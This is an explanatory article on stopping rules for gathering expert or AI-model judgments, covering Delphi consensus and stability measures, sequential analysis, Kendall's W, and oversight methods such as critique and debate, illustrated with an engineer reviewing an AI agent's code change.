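# When to Stop Collecting Human or AI Judgments

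## What does it mean to have enough judgments?

A stopping rule is a condition for ending data collection. Anyone who gathers judgments needs one, because each further judgment takes time or money and might change the result. A judgment is one verdict, rating or ranking of one item, and a judge is the person or AI model that gives it. Medical societies have to decide when to stop when they poll specialists for a guideline, as do AI laboratories when they score one model with a panel of others. Survey researchers, statisticians and AI safety researchers have developed stopping rules largely for different problems, and a rule that works well for one can give misleading results for another.

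Suppose an engineer oversees an AI coding agent that has written a change to the program that handles logins. She must either merge the change into the shared code or send it back. Of the ten judges who have read it, six would merge it and four would not. She could decide now, or she could first ask ten more judges, show the current ten one another's reasons and have them vote again, or ask for another critique, which is a report by a person or a model of a flaw in the work.

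By late 2026, many engineers make this kind of decision every day. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a company that sells AI code review. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of proposed changes. This is a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may be the quickest to adopt AI reviewers, but it doesn't support the idea that a team can solve the problem just by adding more AI reviews.

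### Three ways of asking for more

The engineer's three options look alike on an invoice. They produce different kinds of evidence.

Fresh independent judgments come from judges who have not seen anyone else's verdict. Each verdict is then a new observation, like another toss of a coin with unknown bias, and a statistician can calculate how much each one narrows the uncertainty in the estimate. The calculation assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. Ten copies of one model with the same prompt may all overlook the same bug, and a model that reviews its own code may repeat the misunderstanding that produced the bug. Self-review is common where agents review agents. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 928 review conversations in open-source projects in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the reviewer and the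 author were the same agent.

Asking the same panel again after feedback produces changes of mind. AI models can hold a panel discussion by reading one another's answers and revising their own, which research papers usually call "multi-agent debate". In the common recipe described in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), three to five models each propose an answer and criticize the others' answers for a few rounds, and then a program combines the results. A round is one pass in which every member of the panel answers. Discussion can help. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that ChatEval, a system in which models with different assigned personas discuss the quality of a text, matched human ratings more closely than a single model did. But if the engineer's panel moved from 6–4 to 9–1 after one exchange, she could not tell from the count alone whether three judges had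 been persuaded by a good argument or had given in to the majority.

Searching for flaws that nobody has found yet is different again, because it produces a list. One valid report that an attacker can skip the password check outweighs nine approvals. The engineer wants to know how many serious flaws are still missing from the list, and an empty list may mean sound code or a shallow search. The engineer can't learn much from seeing that reviewers have stopped commenting, either. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that 85–87% of those opened by an AI agent ended after its first comment. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the automated reviewer that checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI and warns teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

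### Where the rules come from

The Delphi method is the best-known procedure for repeatedly questioning a panel of experts. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed it in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The experts answer a questionnaire without knowing who else is on the panel. The organizers send back a summary of the answers, usually an average and a measure of spread, and ask again. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose estimate fell outside the middle half of the answers could defend it or change it. Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment and keeps senior or confident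 members from dominating the panel. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, observed that in most cases opinions start wide apart and converge over the rounds. Convergence was therefore a natural signal for stopping, and Delphi researchers now test both how closely the panel agrees and whether its answers have stopped changing much.

Sequential analysis deals with new observations that arrive one after another. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two designs of projectile by firing them in pairs, and the standard test fixed the number of firings beforehand. With 1,000 firings, for example, the Navy might call design A superior if it won more than 53% of them, design B superior if A won fewer than 47%, and neither superior in between. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a Navy captain named Garret Schuyler objected that this was wasteful,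 because an experienced ordnance officer might see the answer after a few hundred rounds. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis worked on the problem, did not fully solve it, and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Under Wald's method, the investigator accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or observes again after every observation, so the sample size depends on the data. As Wald (1945) explained in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, the investigator sets the tolerable risks of error in advance, and the boundaries for stopping follow from those risks. The boundaries have to allow for repeated testing, since applying an ordinary test after every observation produces false alarms far more often than the test's stated rate.

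Scalable oversight is much younger. It covers methods that people, or weaker models, use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check alone. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described the aim for code as making sure that people's ability to verify it grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. In one such method, critique, a model points out possible bugs and a person checks them, which is usually easier than finding them unaided. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied critique to model-written code at a time when most experiments on oversight still used reading-comprehension questions about short stories.

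Judged debate is another, and it differs from panel discussion in that the debaters are advocates and somebody else decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines it as a game between two AI agents. Both see a question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who ruled as soon as the matter seemed clear could have picked Bali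 after the second statement, Alaska after the third, or Bali again after the fourth. In their ideal version, the debate therefore continues until one debater believes that no further statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

### Four meanings of "enough"

Suppose the engineer's ten judges vote 6 to 4 for merging before they see one another's reasons. She then holds two more rounds, and in each one the judges exchange reasons and vote again. Both votes are still 6 to 4, and nobody changes sides. Whether she has enough judgments depends on which of four meanings of "enough" she has in mind.

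Agreement is how similar different judges' judgments are within one round. It is poor here, because ten judges make 45 pairs and the two judges gave the same verdict in only 21 of them, or 47% (15 pairs among the six, 6 among the four). Coin tosses would match slightly more often on average. The threshold in Delphi studies that set one is often at least 70% or 80% of the panel on one side, and this panel has 60%.

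Stability is how little the judgments change from one round to the next. Here the judges have read one another's reasons twice without changing their answers, so an organizer who stops when the answers settle would stop now. A third exchange of the same reasons would probably end 6 to 4 as well.

Precision is how narrow the range of plausible values is for the quantity being estimated, which here is the share of all comparable judges who would merge the change. If the ten judges voted independently in the first round, a standard 95% interval for that share runs from about 31% to 83%. A hundred independent judges who split in the same proportion would narrow it to between 50% and 69%, and a thousand to between 57% and 63%, but they would disagree with each other as much as the ten did. The second and third rounds don't improve precision, because they came from the same ten judges. If the engineer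 pooled all three rounds as thirty votes, she would get a misleadingly narrow interval of 42% to 75%.

Judgments are sufficient for the decision when they give strong enough evidence to choose an action, given how bad each kind of mistake would be. The same votes can be enough for one team and too few for another. If the engineer's team merges login changes only when at least nine in ten comparable judges would approve, she can send this one back now, because even the top of the first-round interval, 83%, is below 90%. If the team goes by simple majority, ten votes are too few, because she cannot yet tell whether the true share of judges who would approve is above or below 50%.

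Ten judges could agree unanimously on whether the code is safe, hold firm through three rounds, and still be wrong because they share a blind spot. To find out how often such verdicts are correct, somebody has to compare past verdicts with reference labels, the answers that the checker treats as correct. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) builds a stopping rule for panel discussions in this way. After each round, a program looks up earlier discussions that had reached a similar state, counts how often those panels were right, and derives a cautious lower estimate of the chance that the present panel is right. The system acts only when that estimate reaches a preset level, and otherwise defers. The guarantee depends on the earlier discussions being a fair guide to the new one, which they may not be if the code or the models have changed.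 *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses a more modest stopping rule, based on how closely the models' positions align after each round. According to the paper, this rule saves computing but does not itself improve an answer.

### Stopping too early and too late

Someone who stops collecting judgments too early acts on a conclusion that a little more work would have overturned. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an example from the company's own use of its review agents. A one-line change to a live service looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but it would have broken the service's authentication. The agents flagged it, and the engineer later said they would not have caught it alone. This is a vendor's anecdote about its own product, but the situation is believable. Stopping early can also cause the opposite error, when the first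 two judges happen to dislike a sound change and the overseer rejects it.

The obvious price of stopping too late is money and delay. Anthropic put the average review at about 20 minutes and $15–25. A team with 200 proposed changes a week that ordered five extra reviews of each would spend $15,000 to $25,000 a week on them. Human attention costs more still, because somebody has to check what the reviewers report. Trębacz and colleagues weigh each reported bug with a formula:

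P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take 300 minutes to repair later, a report takes 20 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 30. A report with an 80% chance of being right saves 214 minutes on average. One with a 10% chance loses 17, so the engineer would be better off never seeing it. A search that continues after the likely bugs have been found may turn up mostly reports like the second one.

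Stopping late can also damage the evidence from human panels. Panelists get tired as a study goes on. Shang (2023), in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, notes that a two-round Delphi study may take two to six months, and that people with dissenting views may drop out before it ends, which leaves a false appearance of consensus.

MacFarlane and Zierhut (2025), in *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, report that panelists tend to lose interest as the rounds go on and to side with the majority so that the study will end. An organizer who keeps adding rounds in the hope of agreement may get it because panelists want to finish.

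### A cap on rounds is a budget

Many organizers avoid the question by fixing the number of rounds in advance. In one review that MacFarlane and Zierhut cite, 71% of Delphi studies did so. Guides usually recommend two or three rounds, but MacFarlane and Zierhut found no empirical rationale for that number. In another review, only 18 of 126 studies reported a strong consensus after the third round. Designers of AI panel discussions have done much the same, using two rounds in an influential early system and three to five in later ones.

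A cap is often sensible, since money and patience run out. But reaching round three doesn't show that the judges have settled the question, because the round would have come whatever they thought. Designers acknowledge this when they plan for a panel that is still divided at the end. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a system that was tested with both a majority vote and a separate judge for such cases, and did better with the judge. The Navy's 1,000 firings were also a fixed number, but a statistician can calculate the risk of error for a given number of independent firings. Doing the same for three rounds of discussion requires knowing how discussion changes the judges' errors.

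If the engineer's team allows three rounds and the panel is still split 6 to 4 after the third, she may have to decide anyway. She should then record that the rounds ran out with four judges opposed, so that anyone who reads the record after a login failure doesn't think the judging stopped because the code was found safe.

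## How do expert panels decide that no further round is needed?

Most Delphi organizers run a number of rounds they chose beforehand. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014), a review of a random sample of 100 English-language Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009, reports a figure of 71% for this practice. Nearly all of these studies set out to assess consensus, but according to Shang's summary of the review, about 26% never defined it. The sample is old, and practices differ between fields. MacFarlane and Zierhut cite one review in which 45% of nursing education studies reported fixing their criterion for consensus in advance, and another in which 88% of palliative care studies did.

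Organizers who use the panel's answers to decide when to stop can test for agreement or for stability. To test for agreement, they check whether a large enough share of the panel gives the same answer or whether the answers are close together.

### Thresholds for agreement and spread

A percentage threshold is the simplest of these rules. Shang would raise the usual 70% or 80% to at least 90% for matters such as end-of-life guidelines. These figures are less exact than they look because the organizer also has to decide what counts as the same answer. MacFarlane and Zierhut cite a review that found 33 ways of identifying consensus in 126 studies. They also describe a team that applied 25 published definitions to the same Delphi data and found that between 0% and 84% of the items reached consensus, depending on the definition. An organizer who chose the definition after seeing the answers could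 therefore stop after almost any round.

The usual measure of spread is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers. Shang gives the usual limits as 1 point on a four- or five-point scale and 2 points on a ten-point scale. One expert with unusual views has little effect on the interquartile range, but the range can also fail to reflect a sizable minority. If 16 of 20 experts rate a proposal 5 out of 5 and the other four rate it 1, the interquartile range is zero.

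Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, compare rounds using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean. They drop a question once its coefficient has hardly changed. They also treat a value above 1 as a sign of scattered opinion, but on a scale from 1 to 5 such a value would practically never occur. The highest possible value, with five-sixths of a panel at 1 and one-sixth at 5, is about 0.9. The coefficient also depends on where on the scale the disagreement lies. A panel split evenly between 1 and 2 scores 0.33, and a panel split evenly between 4 and 5 scores 0.11, although the experts are one point apart in both.

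A mixed panel can meet a limit on spread because its less expert members have converged, even if its more expert members have not. Chester Jones, in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), described how 61 US Air Force experts in four separate panels ranked thirty proposed systems. On importance to national defense, the panel of planners, whom Jones considered best qualified to judge, converged less than the three laboratory panels. He thought a single mixed panel might have given a false impression of expert agreement.

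### Stability before agreement

In 1979 Dajani, Sincoff and Talley argued that an organizer should decide when to stop by testing whether the answers are stable, and look at the level of agreement only afterwards. While experts are still changing their minds, a figure such as 80% agreement may change in the next round. Once the answers have settled, disagreement is as much a finding as consensus. Under their procedure, the organizer compares each round with the one before and holds another if the answers are still changing. Once the answers are stable, the organizer stops and classifies the result as unanimity, a majority, an even split into two camps, a plurality of less than half, or general disagreement. The engineer whose ten judges stayed at 6 to 4 through three rounds would stop and record a majority.

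To test for stability, Dajani and his co-authors proposed the chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with the counts to expect if the answers did not depend on the round. Suppose that 40 experts split 15 to 25 for and against a proposal in round two, and 23 to 17 in round three. If the round made no difference, each round should show about 19 for and 21 against. The organizer squares each gap between observed and expected, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results:

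4²/19 + 4²/21 + 4²/19 + 4²/21 = 3.21

With two possible answers, this sum would exceed 3.84 by chance alone about one time in twenty. Since 3.21 is lower, the panel counts as stable.

Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, objected that this procedure tests whether the answers are independent of the round, not whether they are stable. They are right about individuals' answers, because the calculation uses only the totals. If twenty supporters and twenty opponents all switched sides, the sum would be zero and the panel would count as perfectly stable. The objection has less force if the organizer cares only about the overall distribution, since independence from the round is then close to what she wants to establish. Even then, the calculation treats the answers as coming from 80 separate people, when 40 people answered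 twice. Kalaian and Kasim advise against comparing the variances of two rounds with an F-test for the same reason.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer had already proposed a measure that avoids significance tests, in another chapter of Linstone and Turoff. They wanted to preserve disagreement, because a distribution with two peaks never registers as consensus but may reveal "an important and apparently insoluble cleft of opinion". Their measure takes four steps:

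1. Count how many participants chose each rating in each of the two rounds.
2. Add up the differences between the two counts, ignoring plus and minus signs.
3. Halve the total, because a person who moves from one rating to another changes two counts.
4. Divide by the number of participants.

In their own Delphi on transport planning, 21 participants weighted nine goals. For one goal, the differences between the first two rounds added up to 12, which makes 6 net changes, or 28.6% of the panel. Between the second and third rounds, the differences added up to 4, which makes 2 net changes, or 9.5%.

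Scheibe and his co-authors set the limit for stability at a 15% change between rounds. They chose it because about 15% of the panelists who had already given the most common rating still changed it in the next round, which they took to be normal variation in a settled panel. By the third round, eight of the nine goals were within the limit. Three of those passed narrowly at 14%, which is three people in a panel of 21. The ninth goal had become less stable, with its change rising from 24% to 33%.

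The 15% may not suit later panels, because ordinary wavering evidently differs from one panel to another and shrinks as the rounds go on. In the same book, Mulgrave and Ducanis reported how often 98 graduate students changed their estimates. Among those whose answers already lay in the middle half of the group, 5% to 30% changed in the second round and 2% to 9% in the third, depending on the type of question and how dogmatic the students were.

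### Counting the switches

McNemar's test deals with the fact that the same people answer twice. It applies to questions with two possible answers, and it ignores everyone who gave the same answer in both rounds. If A experts switched from "disagree" to "agree" and D experts switched from "agree" to "disagree", the statistic is:

(A − D)² / (A + D)

The organizer again compares the result with 3.84. Suppose that in the panel of 40, eleven experts switched to "agree" and three to "disagree", which is one way to get from 15–25 to 23–17. The statistic is (11 − 3)²/14 = 4.57, which is above 3.84, so the panel counts as unstable, although it counted as stable under the chi-squared test.

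Now suppose a panel has only 10 experts, and three change their answers in one direction and one in the other. The statistic is 2²/4 = 1, so the panel counts as stable, although 40% of its members changed their answers, compared with 35% of the larger panel.

The larger panel's result also depends on which version of the formula is used. Kalaian and Kasim give a corrected version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and is usually more accurate for small numbers. It gives 49/14 = 3.5, so the panel of 40 counts as stable after all. An organizer using McNemar's test should therefore say beforehand which version she will use.

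The table applies three of the measures to four imaginary panels. The starting splits are 15–25, 4–6, 20–20 and 500–500.

| Panel | Switches each way | Share who switched | Chi-squared test | McNemar's test, uncorrected | Net change in distribution (limit 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 experts | 11 and 3 | 35% | 3.21, stable | 4.57, unstable | 20%, unstable |
| 10 experts | 3 and 1 | 40% | 0.80, stable | 1.00, stable | 20%, unstable |
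| 40 experts | 10 and 10 | 50% | 0, stable | 0, stable | 0%, stable |
| 1,000 experts | 60 and 35 | 9.5% | 1.25, stable | 6.58, unstable | 2.5%, stable |

All three measures fail to detect the switching in the panel where half the members changed their answers, because the changes cancelled out. McNemar's test also classifies the panel of 1,000 as unstable, though more than nine in ten members kept their answers and the totals barely moved. With that many people, even a trivial shift is unlikely to be due to chance. Scheibe et al.'s measure does not depend on panel size, and it gives the same 20% for the panels of 40 and 10.

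For ratings on a longer scale, many researchers use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the total of the ranks for upward changes with the total for downward ones. Kalaian and Kasim illustrate it with invented ratings from eight experts on a five-point scale. Seven experts change their rating, three of them by two points. The ranks total 13.5 for upward changes and 14.5 for downward ones. The test gives a p-value of 0.93, meaning that an imbalance at least this large would be very common if changes in either direction were equally likely. Kalaian and Kasim conclude that there was "little change" and remove the question from the survey. The net change was small, but an organizer who wants to know whether her experts have made up their minds would learn more from the fact that only one of the eight kept the same rating.

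### Absence of change needs its own test

Organizers who use these tests usually treat a p-value above 0.05 as a sign of stability. But a high p-value can mean either that little changed or that there were too few experts to detect a change. If five members of a ten-person panel all switched to the same side, the exact McNemar test would still give a p-value of 0.06. Under this rule, stability is easiest to declare in the smallest panels, which provide the least evidence of it.

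Kalaian and Kasim describe one rule that instead requires evidence of stability. The organizer correlates the experts' ratings from two rounds and drops the question only if the correlation is significantly above zero. In their example, with six experts, the correlation falls short, so the question goes into another round. A small panel therefore needs a strong correlation to count as stable. However, the rule can miss a shift shared by the whole panel, because the correlation would be perfect even if every expert raised their rating by one point.

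These tests are also easy to read backwards. In a table of Delphi studies in genetic counseling, MacFarlane and Zierhut give one study's criterion for stability as a "significant difference in scores between rounds". A table of criteria in a nursing study lists a Wilcoxon p-value below 0.05 under stability. Taken literally, both criteria would stop a panel because its answers had changed. The nursing table also names the rank-sum test, which is meant for two separate groups, although the signed-rank test would suit one panel answering twice. These may be mistakes in the tables rather than the analyses, but a reader who copied either criterion would stop at the wrong time.

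An equivalence test suits this decision because it requires evidence that the panel is stable. Before the round, the organizer sets a margin, the largest change she is willing to ignore. She calls the panel stable only if the data rule out a larger change. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval for the change must lie inside the margin, which limits the risk of wrongly declaring stability to about 5%.

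Suppose a researcher sets a margin of 15 percentage points for the change in the share of experts who agree. In the panel of 40, that share rose by 20 points, with an interval from roughly 5 to 35. In the panel of 10, it also rose by 20 points, but the interval runs from about −11 to 51. Neither panel has shown stability, because both intervals extend beyond the margin. The smaller panel's interval is wider because ten people provide little evidence.

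In another example from Kalaian and Kasim, eleven experts' average rating rises from 2.73 to 3.55. They again find little change and drop the question, because the p-value is 0.18. But the same calculation gives a 90% interval for the rise of about −0.2 to 1.85 points, so an organizer with a margin of half a point would hold another round.

This protection requires a fairly large panel. If a fifth of the experts change their answers, with equal numbers switching each way, a panel needs about 25 members to show stability within 15 percentage points and about 55 to show it within 10. Many Delphi panels are smaller than that.

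Some organizers could reasonably skip such statistical tests. Delphi panels are hand-picked rather than randomly sampled, and MacFarlane and Zierhut regard the usual analyses as descriptive. Shang doubts whether statistical inference captures stability at all. If an organizer only wants to know whether these ten experts changed their answers, she can count the changes. She still needs to decide how much change is acceptable. MacFarlane and Zierhut suggest, for example, that the average rating should move by no more than 0.2 points. The confidence interval becomes important when she wants to generalize from the panel to a wider group of specialists.

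### Twelve students and eight statements

Holey and colleagues preferred to measure stability person by person, and tried this in a small study. In each of three email rounds, twelve students of nursing, occupational therapy and physiotherapy marked how far they agreed with eight statements about teamwork between professions and ranked the statements by importance. They could also add comments.

To compare one round's rankings with the next, the researchers used weighted kappa. Kappa measures how far two sets of answers match beyond what chance would produce:

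(observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so moving a statement from second place to third counts as a smaller change than moving it from second to eighth. Researchers often use kappa to compare different judges, but Holey and colleagues used it to compare each student's answers with that student's earlier ones. On the scale they adopted, a value from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as substantial agreement and a value above 0.80 as almost perfect agreement.

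The average kappa rose from 0.57 between the first two rounds to 0.66 between the last two, which Holey and colleagues interpreted as growing stability. But kappa for individual statements rose in five cases and fell in three, and only one statement ended above 0.80. The researchers had also reworded some statements between rounds to bring the panel closer to consensus, so some students may have changed their answers because of the new wording.

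Kappa can be low even when most answers stay the same. The students as a group ranked the seventh statement most important in every round, yet its kappa between the first two rounds was only 0.31, the lowest in that comparison. Holey and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of answers was responsible. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the agreement expected by chance is high, so a few changed answers lower kappa sharply. Suppose eight of ten people rank a statement first in both rounds, one moves it from first to second, and one moves it from second to first. Eighty percent of the answers are unchanged, but the agreement expected by chance is 82%, so the unweighted kappa is slightly below zero.

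Agreement with the fourth statement grew even though individual answers kept shifting. In the first round 42% of the students disagreed with it, and by the third nobody did, but its kappa never reached 0.50 because students kept changing how important they thought it was. Whether the statement meets a threshold for agreement also depends on how the answer labels are grouped. In the last round 58% strongly agreed and 42% agreed, so agreement was 100% if the two answers are combined and 58% if they are counted separately.

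Students generally wrote fewer comments as the rounds went on, which Holey and colleagues took as support for the convergence in the numbers. But new themes still appeared in round three for the four statements that students ranked least important, and the number of comments on the eighth statement went up. An organizer who looked only at the spread of the rankings would have missed these late comments. Holey and colleagues advise continuing until the panel offers no new views.

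Twelve people are too few to show that the method works in general, and a kappa from such a small panel is imprecise. *SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions for early phase dose-finding clinical trials* (Espinasse, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in its plan for a Delphi survey on how researchers should report early drug trials. The team aimed for at least 90 participants. For each item, they would calculate the percentage of people who gave the same rating in both rounds and a weighted kappa, each with a 95% confidence interval. Every change of rating lowers this percentage, including changes that cancel out across the panel. The plan comes close to an equivalence test, but it set no minimum for the lower end of either interval. An executive committee would decide whether the panel had reached consensus and stability, and whether a third round was likely to add anything.

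### When panelists leave between rounds

Two of Holey's twelve students did not answer the second questionnaire. Seven students agreed with the third statement in every round, but the share who agreed rose from 58% to 70% when only ten answered, then fell to 59% when all twelve answered again. Both of the absent students disagreed with the statement when they returned. An organizer with a 70% threshold would have stopped after the second round and announced a consensus that was due entirely to two missing replies.

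Larger panels lose people too. Shang reports dropout rates in classical Delphi studies ranging from 0% to 92%. According to Kalaian and Kasim, when experts miss a questionnaire, organizers usually exclude them from later rounds and remove their records before the final analysis. This keeps the data tidy but removes any evidence that the people who left held different views. Espinasse and colleagues planned to let registered participants return after missing a round, and to calculate how closely answers matched between rounds only for people who had answered every round.

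Sher, Yasmeen and Bashir combined these rules in *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum* (January 2026). They asked specialists which ideas dental students must master before the rest of orthodontics makes sense to them. They set their stopping criteria in advance: three rounds, at least 80% agreement, and stability between successive rounds, defined as a McNemar p-value above 0.05. Of 39 proposed concepts, 34 reached consensus.

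Sher and colleagues set their criteria for agreement and stability in advance, which kept them from choosing convenient ones later. But they used these criteria only to sort the concepts. Every item from the second round went into the third, including those that had already passed, and the study ended there because they had capped it at three rounds to limit fatigue and dropout.

The stability criterion was also easy to meet. With 35 experts, nine could switch one way and two the other, and an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.065. The panel would count as stable even though the share in favor had moved by 20 percentage points. The experts could answer "agree", "disagree" or "indecisive", but the standard test takes only two answers. Researchers therefore have to merge two of the answers or use an extended version of the test, and their choice can affect the result. Sher and colleagues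 observed that participants tended to stick to their first answers and were reluctant to answer the same questions again, so some of the stability may reflect tiredness rather than settled opinion.

Their panel shrank from 41 experts to 38 and then to 35. Nothing in the article suggests that dissenters were more likely to leave, but if they were, a concept could pass on both agreement and stability without gaining any supporters. Suppose 32 of the 41 experts support a concept in the first round, which is 78% and below the threshold. If three opponents then leave and nobody changes an answer, support rises to 32 of 38, or 84%, which is above the threshold. McNemar's test uses only the people who answered in both rounds, so it detects no change. An organizer can check for this by carrying forward the last known answer of everyone who left, which in this example returns support to 78%.

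## What does Kendall's W say about whether to stop?

Percentage thresholds and McNemar's test deal with one question at a time. Many panels instead rank a whole list, such as research priorities or candidate answers, and their organizers often measure agreement with Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published it in 1939. W is a single number between 0 and 1, calculated from all the judges' rankings.

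### From rankings to a number

Suppose the engineer's coding agent has written four versions of the login change, and three AI judges rank them from best (1) to worst (4).

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

If the judges agreed completely, the totals would be as far apart as possible: 3, 6, 9 and 12. If their preferences cancelled out, every total would be close to the mean of 7.5. To measure the spread, the engineer squares each total's distance from the mean and adds up the results:

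S = 3.5² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 4.5² = 35

Complete agreement would give 45, so W is 35/45, or 0.78. For m judges who rank n items, the general formula is:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is closely related to Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/avsp* gives the average correlation over all pairs of judges as (mW − 1)/(m − 1). Here the average is 0.67, because judge 1's correlation with each of the others is 0.8 and the correlation between judges 2 and 3 is 0.4.

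The conversion is useful because the meaning of W depends on the number of judges, m. Judges who rank at random produce an average W of 1/m, which is 0.5 for two judges, 0.33 for three and 0.04 for 28. A W of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an average correlation of 0 with two judges and 0.48 with 28.

Judges who score items instead of ranking them often produce ties, and each tied item then gets the average of the ranks the tied items occupy. If all three judges scored A and B as good and C and D as poor, A and B would each get rank 1.5 and C and D would each get 3.5. S would be 36 and W only 0.80, although the judges agree completely. To correct for this, the engineer computes t³ − t for each group of t items that a judge tied, adds up the results across judges, multiplies the sum by m, and subtracts the product from the bottom of the formula, which raises W to 1 in this example. R Documentation's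 *Kendall's coefficient of concordance W*, which describes a function in the statistical software R, recommends the correction whenever judges did not truly rank the items, but the function leaves it off by default.

### A complete reversal leaves W unchanged

Now suppose the three judges read one another's reasons and each reverses their own ranking. The totals become 11, 9, 7 and 3. S is still 35 and W is still 0.78, even though Version D has moved from last place to first and every judge has changed the rank of every version.

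W measures agreement, so an organizer has to test for stability separately. Here the correlation between each judge's old and new rankings would be −1.

### Schmidt's rule for ending the rounds

In 1997 Roy Schmidt proposed a procedure for Delphi panels that produce rankings. The experts suggest items, cut the list to the most important ones, and then rank those over several rounds. Schmidt described a W of 0.1 as very weak agreement, 0.3 as weak, 0.5 as moderate, 0.7 as strong and 0.9 as unusually strong. The organizer stops when agreement is strong or when W levels off.

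Chaves, Mazzon and Souza (2012), in *Proposition of a Method to Measure Rankings Using the Delphi Technique*, describe leveling off as no significant increase in W over three consecutive rounds. They say the organizer can also stop after W increases significantly from one round to the next. Taken literally, this would end the study just when the experts were moving closer together, so W presumably also has to reach a high level.

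An organizer who stops when W levels off can finish with a divided panel and report the division. But W stayed level even in the example where every judge reversed their ranking, so the organizer should also check that the rankings have settled.

The verbal labels for W are conventions. By default, R Documentation's *Interpret Kendall's Coefficient of Concordance W* uses a scale that Landis and Koch designed for agreement on categories and that Holey and colleagues adopted for kappa. On that scale a W of 0.3 is "fair" agreement, whereas Schmidt called it weak. Neither set of labels accounts for the number of judges, so three judges who ranked at random would reach "fair" agreement on average.

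### Why a significant W is a poor reason to stop

To test whether rankings are more alike than chance would produce, researchers calculate m(n − 1)W and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the three AI judges, the result is 3 × 3 × 0.78 = 7.0, below the threshold of 7.81, so their agreement is not statistically significant even though Schmidt would call it strong. The chi-squared method is only approximate for such a small panel, but an exact calculation also falls just short of significance, with a p-value of 0.054.

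In large panels, by contrast, even weak agreement can be statistically significant. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Establishment of an indicator framework for the transmission risk*, asked 28 experts to rate possible indicators of the risk that visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies, would be transmitted in the hilly parts of China. For the most detailed indicators, W fell from 0.277 in the first round to 0.187 in the second. Both values had p below 0.05, and Luo and colleagues called the outcome satisfactory.

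With 28 judges and 25 items, even a W of 0.054, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.02, would be significant. The test was therefore almost certain to give a significant result, whether the judges were moving closer together or further apart.

Other Delphi studies show how little agreement is needed for a significant result. In *A county-level indicator framework for assessing schistosomiasis transmission risk in post-transmission-interruption China* (2026), 31 experts rated indicators for another parasitic disease. W fell for importance and rationality and rose for operability, and every p-value was below 0.001. *Construction of a quality evaluation index system for nutrition nursing clinics* (2026) treats significant results as evidence of "a good level of agreement", where W ranged from 0.327 to 0.505. The table compares the most detailed indicators in the leishmaniasis and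 nutrition studies with the importance ratings in the schistosomiasis study. The number of items in the schistosomiasis study and the number of experts in the nutrition study were calculated from the published test statistics.

| Study | Experts | Items, round 1 to 2 | W, round 1 to 2 | Average correlation, round 1 to 2 | Lowest significant W in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 28 | 39 to 25 | 0.277 to 0.187 | 0.25 to 0.16 | 0.054 |
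| *A county-level indicator framework* | 31 | 67 to 54 | 0.258 to 0.186 | 0.23 to 0.16 | 0.043 |
| *Construction of a quality evaluation index system* | 17 | 85 to 107 | 0.392 to 0.405 | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.073 |

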